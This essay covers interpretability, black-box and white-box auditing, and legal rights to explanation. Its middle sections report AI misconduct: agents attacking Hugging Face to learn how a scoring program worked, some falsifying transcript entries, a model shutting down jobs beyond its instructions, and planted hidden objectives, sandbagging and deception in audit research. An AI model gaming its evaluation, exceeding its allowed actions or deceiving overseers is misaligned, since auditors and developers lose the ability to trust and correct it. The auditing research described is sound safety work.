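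The evidence supports the claim about learning better than the one about opacity in general. It may be impossible to say in advance whether a network will come to use the token or the compression, and hard to say afterwards why one run used the token and another did not. But the weights stop changing when training ends, so an engineer can then test whether this network uses the token, even if its training was unpredictable. The explanation of the clock network came from examining the finished network.

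The overall result may be fairly stable even when the details are sensitive. Three copies of NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English, ended up with completely different weights but grouped letters and sounds in much the same way. Stein and Raidl similarly suggest that finding the right level of coarse-graining, or simplified description, might be a promising route.

### Whether complex systems reduce to their parts

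Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott want to replace part-by-part explanation with such higher-level descriptions. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, with properties that their individual parts lack. Meteorologists do not track every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

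Another argument concerns size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte. If a description that short captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Any readable account must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also think the results are poor for the effort spent. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, the parts they had identified worked less well. In March 2025 the company made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests.

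Defenders of mechanistic work can reply that a partial account is enough to make predictions and change what a network does. When researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model named Sacramento instead of Austin. Others predicted from a circuit that a long text would make their model miscount nested brackets, and it did. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) lists further uses, including updating the information stored in a model, steering its behaviour, and diagnosing false statements and coding errors. These successes weaken the charge that the work has produced almost nothing. They do not answer the point about unusual cases, because someone who has found the neurons for the token may still not know how the network responds to a pacemaker of the same shape.

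Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to them that single components offer little insight. Redundancy does make it harder to find out what a component does, but the component can still have a definite function. People can live with one kidney, for example, and we can still explain what kidneys do.

Their own proposal is representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks has worked on this method and reports using it to make models more honest. It may well be more practical, but the comparison with the weather does not show that a good high-level description exists. Lillicrap and Kording explain why a similar comparison fails for brains. Temperature can summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any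 trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole past. A network's weights are more like brain cells in this respect. Nguyen adds that researchers in established sciences usually know at which level to look for an explanation, but in deep learning they often do not. A behaviour may come from single neurons, interactions between layers, the training process, the data or a combination of these.

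He also warns that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. High-level descriptions therefore need testing as much as circuits do. For example, if painting a black square over the token lowers the score, the network may be detecting the token or just a bright corner. Moving the token to the opposite corner or replacing it with a white square would help to tell the two apart.

### Explanations that are useful but not wholly true

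Páez thinks the demand for complete truth is part of the problem. A subway map changes the distances between stations and the routes of the tunnels, yet passengers understand the subway better from it than from an accurate survey. Engineers use Newton's physics, which is strictly false, to explain why a bridge collapsed. He therefore recommends interpretative models, such as small decision trees that imitate a neural network's outputs. A good model must fit the network well enough, make clear where it fails, and suit its users' knowledge and available time.

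A transit map can distort distances safely because passengers mainly need the stations and connections, which it shows correctly. Someone simplifying the X-ray network, however, does not know beforehand what is safe to leave out. Suppose that nearly every X-ray with the token also shows a shadow on the lung. A decision tree that mentions only the shadow could then agree with the network on 95 per cent of X-rays and still omit the network's use of the token, which is what the hospital most needs to know about. Páez's requirement that a model be clear about its limits would help, but people can meet it only by testing the tree on X-rays that have the shadow without the token, or the token without the shadow.

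He also goes too far when he says that a true causal explanation of a machine-learning decision is impossible in principle. We have such an explanation for the clock network, and an experiment with the token could establish a modest one for the X-ray. His case is more convincing for large networks, where a complete explanation would be useless to most people even if somebody produced it.

A network can be accurate on past data because of a pattern that will not hold in future. Relying on it therefore requires some grasp of how it reaches its results, and Páez does not conclude that knowing its inputs and outputs is enough.

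### Discoveries checked by other means

Sometimes nobody needs to explain the network, because scientists can check its result by other means. Duede argues that opacity matters mainly in the context of justification, in which scientists show that an idea is right, and less in the context of discovery, in which they look for promising ideas.

One of his examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of a knot and a number called its signature, which comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Gradients showed that three of the measurements mattered most. The mathematicians used these three to formulate a conjecture, found counterexamples, revised it and proved the new version. The proof does not rely on the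 network, so a fault in the network would not invalidate it.

His other example is predicting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. The best existing theory predicted their locations with an AUC of 0.583, not much better than guessing, while a network reached 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress, which they had not thought relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in those predictions. They could then assess a theory based on these quantities by the ordinary standards of their field.

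Duede and Davey extend the idea to proofs too long for any person to read. An opaque model can produce the proof, and a separate program can check every step using rules that people understand. They argue that mathematicians would then know that the theorem is true, but that a network that only output the right answer would not give them mathematical knowledge, even if it had never been wrong.

These cases depend on a check that does not share the network's faults. A hospital has such a check if it uses the network only to set the order in which a radiologist examines every patient. If she examines only patients with high scores, she can correct false alarms caused by the token, but she will never see the patients with pneumonia whose scores were low because their X-rays had no token.

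## Auditing a system whose workings cannot be read

A hospital that wants to buy the X-ray network will probably ask an independent auditor to check it first. The audit usually starts with tests, because they don't require access to the network's insides. The auditor submits X-rays and compares the network's scores with what doctors later found.

### What 3,000 successful tests establish

Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 X-rays at random and the network gets all of them right. It may still fail occasionally, since a rare failure need not turn up in 3,000 tries. If it fails on a share p of X-rays, the chance that it passes every test is

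(1 − p)^3,000

The chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests falls to 5 per cent when the failure rate, p, is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this rate the 95 per cent upper bound, because a network with a higher rate would fail at least one of the tests more than 95 per cent of the time. At 0.1 per cent, the network would still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure, each checked against a reliable diagnosis.

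The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the network will be used on. If all 3,000 X-rays come from the hospital that puts a metal token in the corner, a network that relies on the token can pass every test. The hospital might then replace some of its equipment, so that a tenth of new X-rays have no token. If the network gets 30 per cent of those wrong, its overall failure rate is at least 3 per cent, thirty times the bound. Testing three million more X-rays with the token would not have revealed the problem. One of the real pneumonia networks likewise did much better on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data than on patients in Indiana.

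Auditors can deliberately test unusual cases, such as X-rays with the token painted out. A single failure then proves that a fault exists. But if the network passes, the auditor can't use the formula to calculate a bound, because hand-picked cases are not a random sample. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds that a developer who knows the tests in advance can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

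### Outputs, weights and records

Casper and colleagues classify audits by what the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the code, the documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. The table applies these levels to the X-ray network.

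| Access | What the auditor could do | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Cover parts of an X-ray and compare the scores | A cue that nobody thinks of covering |
| Weights and activations | Test whether neurons that respond to the token affect the score | A cue that the available tools do not pick out |
| Training data and records | Count how often the token and pneumonia occur together | Whether this network came to use the token |

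Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. Gradients show directly which small changes to an image would alter the output most, whereas many black-box methods must estimate them from many queries. Further training can also expose abilities that a developer has tried to suppress. Researchers have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a language model's safety training, so a model that refuses dangerous requests during a test may still be able to fulfil them.

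They also claim that inspecting a model can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which tests alone cannot do without extra assumptions. Their example is a language model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had presented as conservative or liberal, the model would have nothing to base such tailoring on. That would be good evidence, but in practice an auditor tries only a few classifiers, and a better one might succeed. A successful classifier wouldn't prove the fault either, because the model may hold the information without using it. For example, researchers could predict a patient's race from the disease network's activations, but this doesn't prove that the network used race.

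*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, mainly because queries provide concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, whatever is inside it. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is insufficient, since an audit may need other forms of access as well.

An auditor can learn a lot about a small model from its outputs alone. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability from 25 facts about each patient. They then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only query the models and was not told that any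 flaws had been planted.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The researchers' own script found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for. Astra also wrote a simplified formula for each model, and for two neural networks the researchers tested whether access to the weights improved the formulas. Formulas written with access reproduced 95.1 per cent of the variation in the networks' log-odds, and those written without it reproduced 94.7 per cent, so access made hardly any difference.

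The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these were real but small irregularities, though 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A hospital would therefore need somebody to verify each report. The same approach may not work on an X-ray, where the inputs are thousands of pixels rather than 25 named facts.

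Developers reasonably object that if they give outsiders the weights, someone might leak them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tools on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or having them work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. They point out that nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already handle secrets of this kind. When they wrote in January 2024, the known voluntary audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access.

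### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers test auditing methods by hiding something in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues organised such an auditing game with a language model they had trained to pursue reward hacking as an objective and not to reveal it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training in ways the developer did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

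The techniques Marks and colleagues used included two simple ones. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and they had it continue plain text outside the chat format. A model trained to withhold information when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when it writes other kinds of text.

A game with four teams is a small test, and a team can't repeat it after learning the answer. AuditBench therefore replaces the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigates 56 language models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent always has an ordinary chat interface, and the researchers add one auditing tool at a time. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each tool. It makes up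 to ten guesses per run, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right.

| Tool added to the chat interface | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied starts for plain text | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts for the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied openings forced on the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, although they need more than the chat window an ordinary customer gets. A second language model wrote the varied prompts for them, and without that model they did no better than chat alone.

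White-box tools helped the agent with some models and hindered it with others. In one model trained to argue against AI regulation, for instance, sparse autoencoders drew the agent's attention to features for that topic. The agent then found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone, but it found the behaviour in 15 runs with either of two black-box tools. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

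Extra information can make an audit worse if the auditor uses it badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their auditing agent often did not use its tools well. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following these up. In another case, the model being audited cheated on programming tests, and the autoencoder correctly showed features for programming competitions. Despite this strong clue, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. These results are better evidence of how one agent uses current tools than of the value of access to the weights.

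The agent's success also depended heavily on how a behaviour had been planted. The researchers planted some behaviours with documents describing them and others with conversations demonstrating them. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has learned an unwanted behaviour by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates tools with a similar method, also says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

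At these rates, an audit that finds nothing still leaves a lot of doubt. If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, an audit that catches 58 per cent of them and never raises a false alarm will pass 942 models, 42 of which have a hidden behaviour. The risk for a model that passes is therefore about 4.5 per cent, down from 10 per cent before the audit. If the audit catches only 22 per cent, the risk falls to about 8 per cent.

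A real audit would also raise false alarms. All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would report one in a model without any. The agent is allowed ten guesses, so even a successful run can include nine wrong ones. Other methods are at an earlier stage. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a method meant to expose a behaviour by training the model further on examples of it. Its stated limitations include that it does not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or wrongly reports one. An auditor must also already have examples of the behaviour.

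Theorists have also shown that a person can plant some kinds of behaviour in a model so that no practical search would find them, even one with full access to it.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers often release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported trying out attribution graphs, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (models that describe another model's activations in words) as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. In a section on internal evidence in its later card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes monitoring activations on a large scale in records from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model's successful attempts at a task.

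Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes went beyond their instructions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, one that was asked to end a single evaluation job also shut down others. Using its tools, Anthropic found that features related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active during some of the model's unwanted actions. Auditors can use such findings to decide which records to read first. How well the findings show what the model was doing depends on how accurate the labels are, because a feature labelled "concealment" might also be active when a model merely writes about hiding something.

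Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of being in a test in Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, the model behaved deceptively more often. The increase was larger than in other recent models. A low rate of deception in ordinary tests may therefore underestimate the rate in use, which undermines the assumption behind the 3/3,000 calculation. An auditor who saw only the outputs could easily have missed this effect.

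The finding changed how people should read the test results, but it did not stop the release. Anthropic, which was both the developer and the auditor, called the finding moderately concerning and decided how much weight to give the evidence.

Some readers think that system cards still claim too much. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that in places the card's "reassurance outruns the evidence". The card rates the alignment risk as very low, but according to the post, some of the behavioural measures may not capture what they are meant to, the model may recognise tests, and very similar models did some of the judging. The post criticises how much the card concludes from its tests, without claiming that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. That criticism seems fair given what Anthropic itself found in Opus 4.7.

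### Working out afterwards why a system acted

In July 2026, during a test of their computer-security skills, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August.

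The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on two sets of records, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and full written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, and both sets of records contained text, not weights or activations.

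The agents might have attacked to steal the answers to their test, or to learn how the program that scored it worked so that they could trick it. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the second aim. It had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and classify their motives. The models classified learning about the scoring program as the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. When the classification allowed several motives per agent, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records.

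These figures support METR's conclusion but do not firmly establish it. The two motives overlapped in most agents, and METR writes that they were often hard to separate and that it had no time to check the classification carefully. The written reasoning may also leave things out, as the experiments with hints showed. But the agents' actions also support the conclusion. Many believed their tasks were impossible, and some gave up their own chance of passing to collect information about the scoring program for the others.

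The records were also needed to understand what the agents did. The agents wrote that the program would check *how* they had obtained an answer, and they spent days looking for a way around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched such a check on, so knowing only the test's real settings would not have been enough to explain the agents' behaviour.

METR acknowledges other weaknesses in its investigation. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small and obvious cases. Most transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. METR was also less confident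 in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove confidential information, although METR says any important removals are marked. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. A commenter on LessWrong's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should require companies to admit investigators after serious incidents.

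The agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover this, including whether particular training runs rewarded such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. The transcripts can show what reasons the agents wrote down in July, but explaining the behaviour by the training objective and data would require the training records.

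### What the law requires auditors to check

On 7 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The audit requirement in the law, Senate Bill 315, applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California and New York have similar laws but do not require audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

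Each company must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The statute describes the annual audit as an "independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, auditors must check whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. Cooley (2026) regards this as a move from self-reporting to verification and compares it with the audits that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms.

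This kind of verification is useful because a company that has promised certain tests can no longer simply claim to have run them. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without learning how its model works. If a hospital's framework required 3,000 tests on its own X-rays, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance while the network still relied on the token. An audit's value will depend largely on how demanding the framework is and what the auditor gets to see. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists access for auditors among the bill's requirements, along with rules on keeping and publishing the results.

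Other laws require tests of outcomes. Casper and colleagues mention New York City's rule requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. Such an audit can detect that a tool treats two groups differently even if nobody can read the network. But Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still be biased in how it reaches its decisions.

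## Giving reasons for decisions and holding someone responsible

Audits assess a system as a whole, but an applicant refused by a bank wants to know the reasons for her own refusal. If the refusal was a mistake, she may also want somebody held responsible for the harm. These demands are separate, because the bank can give accurate reasons without owing her anything, and a manufacturer may have to pay for an injury that nobody can fully explain.

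### A phone contract for €10 a month

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision is based on a contract or her agreement, she can give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

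Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the decision in her case. The GDPR mentions such an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that there was no right to one. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that there is.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had done enough. CK sued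 again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year.

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, states the general test slightly more fully, saying that CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how.

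Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. According to the judgment, a company that makes this claim must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

The ruling on formulas suits neural networks well, because CK would learn nothing from a list of weights and an expert would learn little more. It is less clear how a company could describe the "principles actually applied" by a network when nobody wrote any. The Court's suggestion about different data offers a way round this, since anyone who can run the network can change the data and see how the result changes. But the Court left the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough for CK. Judging by the expert's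 list, the agency's system was probably a table of points and not a neural network. No court has yet ruled on whether such answers are enough when the company itself can't interpret its model.

The words "actually applied" also matter, because they require a faithful explanation. CK had good reason to doubt hers, as the score she received did not match the refusal, but she could not check it. Joshua Kroll and colleagues had proposed a technical solution to this kind of problem in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). Before making any decisions, the agency publishes a short string of characters calculated from its model and a secret random number. If it later swaps the model, the string will no longer match. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets the customer confirm that her result came from that model and her data without seeing the model. This would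 have shown CK whether the score she received was the real one, but not why the model produced it.

### Counterfactual explanations

The type of answer the Court suggested is called a counterfactual explanation. It describes how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to change. For example, a lender might tell someone who earns £30,000 that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving such explanations for automated decisions.

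To find such an explanation, a computer looks for an altered file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real file, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered file, y′ is the output she wanted, and d is the distance between the two files. The first term brings the output closer to the one she wanted, and the second keeps the changes small. λ sets how much the first term counts, and the computer raises it until the output is close enough. Nobody has to interpret the model's weights to do this.

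The bank's single neuron takes only three yes-or-no facts, so a clerk can try the alternatives. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose probability of default is 0.5 or more. The applicant has missed a payment, has recently moved and has no stable job.

| Change to her file | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | Refuse |
| No recent move | 0.73 | Refuse |
| Stable job | 0.50 | Refuse |
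| Stable job and no recent move | 0.38 | Accept |
| No missed payment | 0.38 | Accept |

The bank can truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her without the missed payment, and also that it would have accepted her with a stable job and no recent move. The first answer helps her if the record of the missed payment is wrong, because she can dispute it. If the record is right, the second answer is more useful, because she can't undo the missed payment but can look for a steady job and stay where she is. A search for the answer that changes the fewest facts would return only the first. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, but the lender still chooses which ones.

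A lender can use this freedom to hide a bad reason. Suppose the neuron also adds 0.8 to the score of anyone who applied at the station branch. An applicant there who has missed a payment, and has neither a stable job nor a recent move, scores −1 + 2 + 0.8 = 1.8, which gives a probability of 0.86. Without the missed payment, she would score −0.2, which gives a probability of 0.45, and get the loan. The lender can tell her this and never mention the branch. Changing the branch alone would only lower the probability to 0.73, so even a lender who searched honestly for the smallest change that would get her the loan would not pick out the branch. She would have to ask specifically about the branch to learn that it counted against her.

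Counterfactuals are less useful for images. The smallest change that alters a network's output for an X-ray may well be an adversarial one, which no doctor could see. A patient would learn nothing from hearing that her score would have been lower if several hundred pixels had been slightly darker. Searching only among changes that people can recognise, such as removing the metal token, avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide in advance which changes to include.

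### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act sets further requirements for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's credit and many medical devices that use AI. Article 13 requires such systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or hospital. *Recital 72*, in the Act's preamble, gives the "opacity and complexity" of certain systems as the reason for this requirement. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it out of habit, and override or stop it.

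Neither article requires anyone to explain how a network computed each output. A developer could probably meet much of Article 13 with clear instructions on what a score means, how accurate it is and where it is known to fail. The lack of a requirement to explain outputs weakens Article 14, because a radiologist who does not know about the token can override the X-ray network's score but has no reason to do so.

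The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that introduces its network in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore remain exempt from both articles indefinitely.

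*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets a person affected by a decision demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. She can do so only if the decision rests on the output of a system listed in Annex III, affects her legally or in a similarly significant way, and in her view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

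This right is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it can apply even when a bank employee reads the network's score and then makes the decision. But it covers only high-risk systems, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc argues that these limits may reduce its practical effect. The right would not help the X-ray patient, because diagnostic imaging falls under Annex I. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful, and argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. A list of the facts that a network received would hardly be enough for that.

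It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Before the Omnibus, an Austrian government consumer manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus delays only certain sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so that date still seems to apply. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the delayed part, and a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. The exemption for older systems causes a similar problem, because it refers to the whole Act and not just to Articles 13 and 14. Courts will have to settle both points.

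### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just tell her that her score was too low. The official commentary adds that a lender must disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant may not see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why each reason counted against her.

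The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender using a scoring system to pick the reasons. It can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The bank's neuron shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose 20 per cent of all applicants have missed a payment, 60 per cent have a stable job and 20 per cent have recently moved. Compared with the average for all applicants, the applicant's missed payment puts her 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 points higher, her lack of a stable job 0.9 and her move 0.4, so the missed payment is the main reason.

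Now suppose the bank compares her with the people it only just accepted, those with a probability of 0.38. Nine in ten of them have a missed payment, a stable job and no recent move. The others have a recent move, no missed payment and no stable job. Compared with this group, her missed payment adds only 0.2 points, her move 0.45 and her lack of a stable job 1.35. Her lack of a stable job is now the main reason, and her missed payment is the smallest. Both notices would be accurate. The order of the reasons changed even though this model has only three inputs and no hidden layer. For a neural network, the lender's choice of attribution method could change it again.

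In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, stated that the law does not let a lender use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The CFPB also warned that explanations calculated afterwards are approximations, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In a second circular, in 2023, it told lenders not to pick the nearest item from its sample form if that item did not reflect the real reason.

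CFPB (2025) withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other documents, and lists them in *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that guidance that went further than the statutes was unlawful, and that it should reissue even lawful guidance only if that guidance reduced the burden of compliance.

The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it still applies after the withdrawal. An applicant can still argue in court that "the model is too complicated" is not a reason, but she can no longer cite a current statement from the regulator to support her argument.

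### Two American cases about secret formulas

Two American courts have considered whether the government may use scores that the people affected can't examine. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin. The judge had seen a report from a commercial program called COMPAS that rated Loomis as having a high risk of reoffending. The company that made COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not contest the score without knowing how the program had weighed the facts about him.

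The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers about himself that the score was based on, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score. It required future reports to warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the program classifies minority offenders.

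Teachers in Houston had more success when they challenged their school district's use of EVAAS, a program that estimated each teacher's contribution from pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores, but it did not check the scores itself, and the software company kept its code secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were calculated correctly. It let them go to trial on the claim that this denied them a fair procedure, and rejected their other claims. The court observed that the company could keep its code secret, but that the district might then have to give up its policy of dismissing teachers over low scores. The district settled the case and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

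The results differ partly because the scores were used differently. Loomis's score was one item in a judge's file, whereas a teacher could lose her job on the basis of hers. Even so, the reasoning in *Loomis* is weak on how evidence is weighed, because someone who can confirm that her file correctly records a missed payment still does not know whether it counted for 2 points or 20. The required warning calls for caution but does not specify how much a judge should discount the score.

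The Houston ruling gives people more protection against secrecy, but not against systems that are hard to understand even when fully disclosed. If the district had used a neural network and published the file, a teacher's expert could have verified her score, as the court wanted, without finding out why it was low.

### The responsibility gap

A good explanation does not by itself make anyone answerable for harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what a learning machine does. Normally, people blame a machine's operator if she ignores the instructions, and its manufacturer if the machine does not behave as the instructions describe. Both practices assume that somebody could predict and control what the machine does. Matthias argued that a learning machine's makers cannot predict its behaviour even in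 principle, because it depends on what the machine has learned. The machine cannot take the blame either. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that the traditional idea of responsibility will not cover everything they do.

His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. The X-ray network's weights stop changing before the hospital buys it, so its developer and the hospital can both test the same network that will be used on patients. Part of the problem remains, because nobody decided that the network should use the token, and the people who trained it may not have known that it did.

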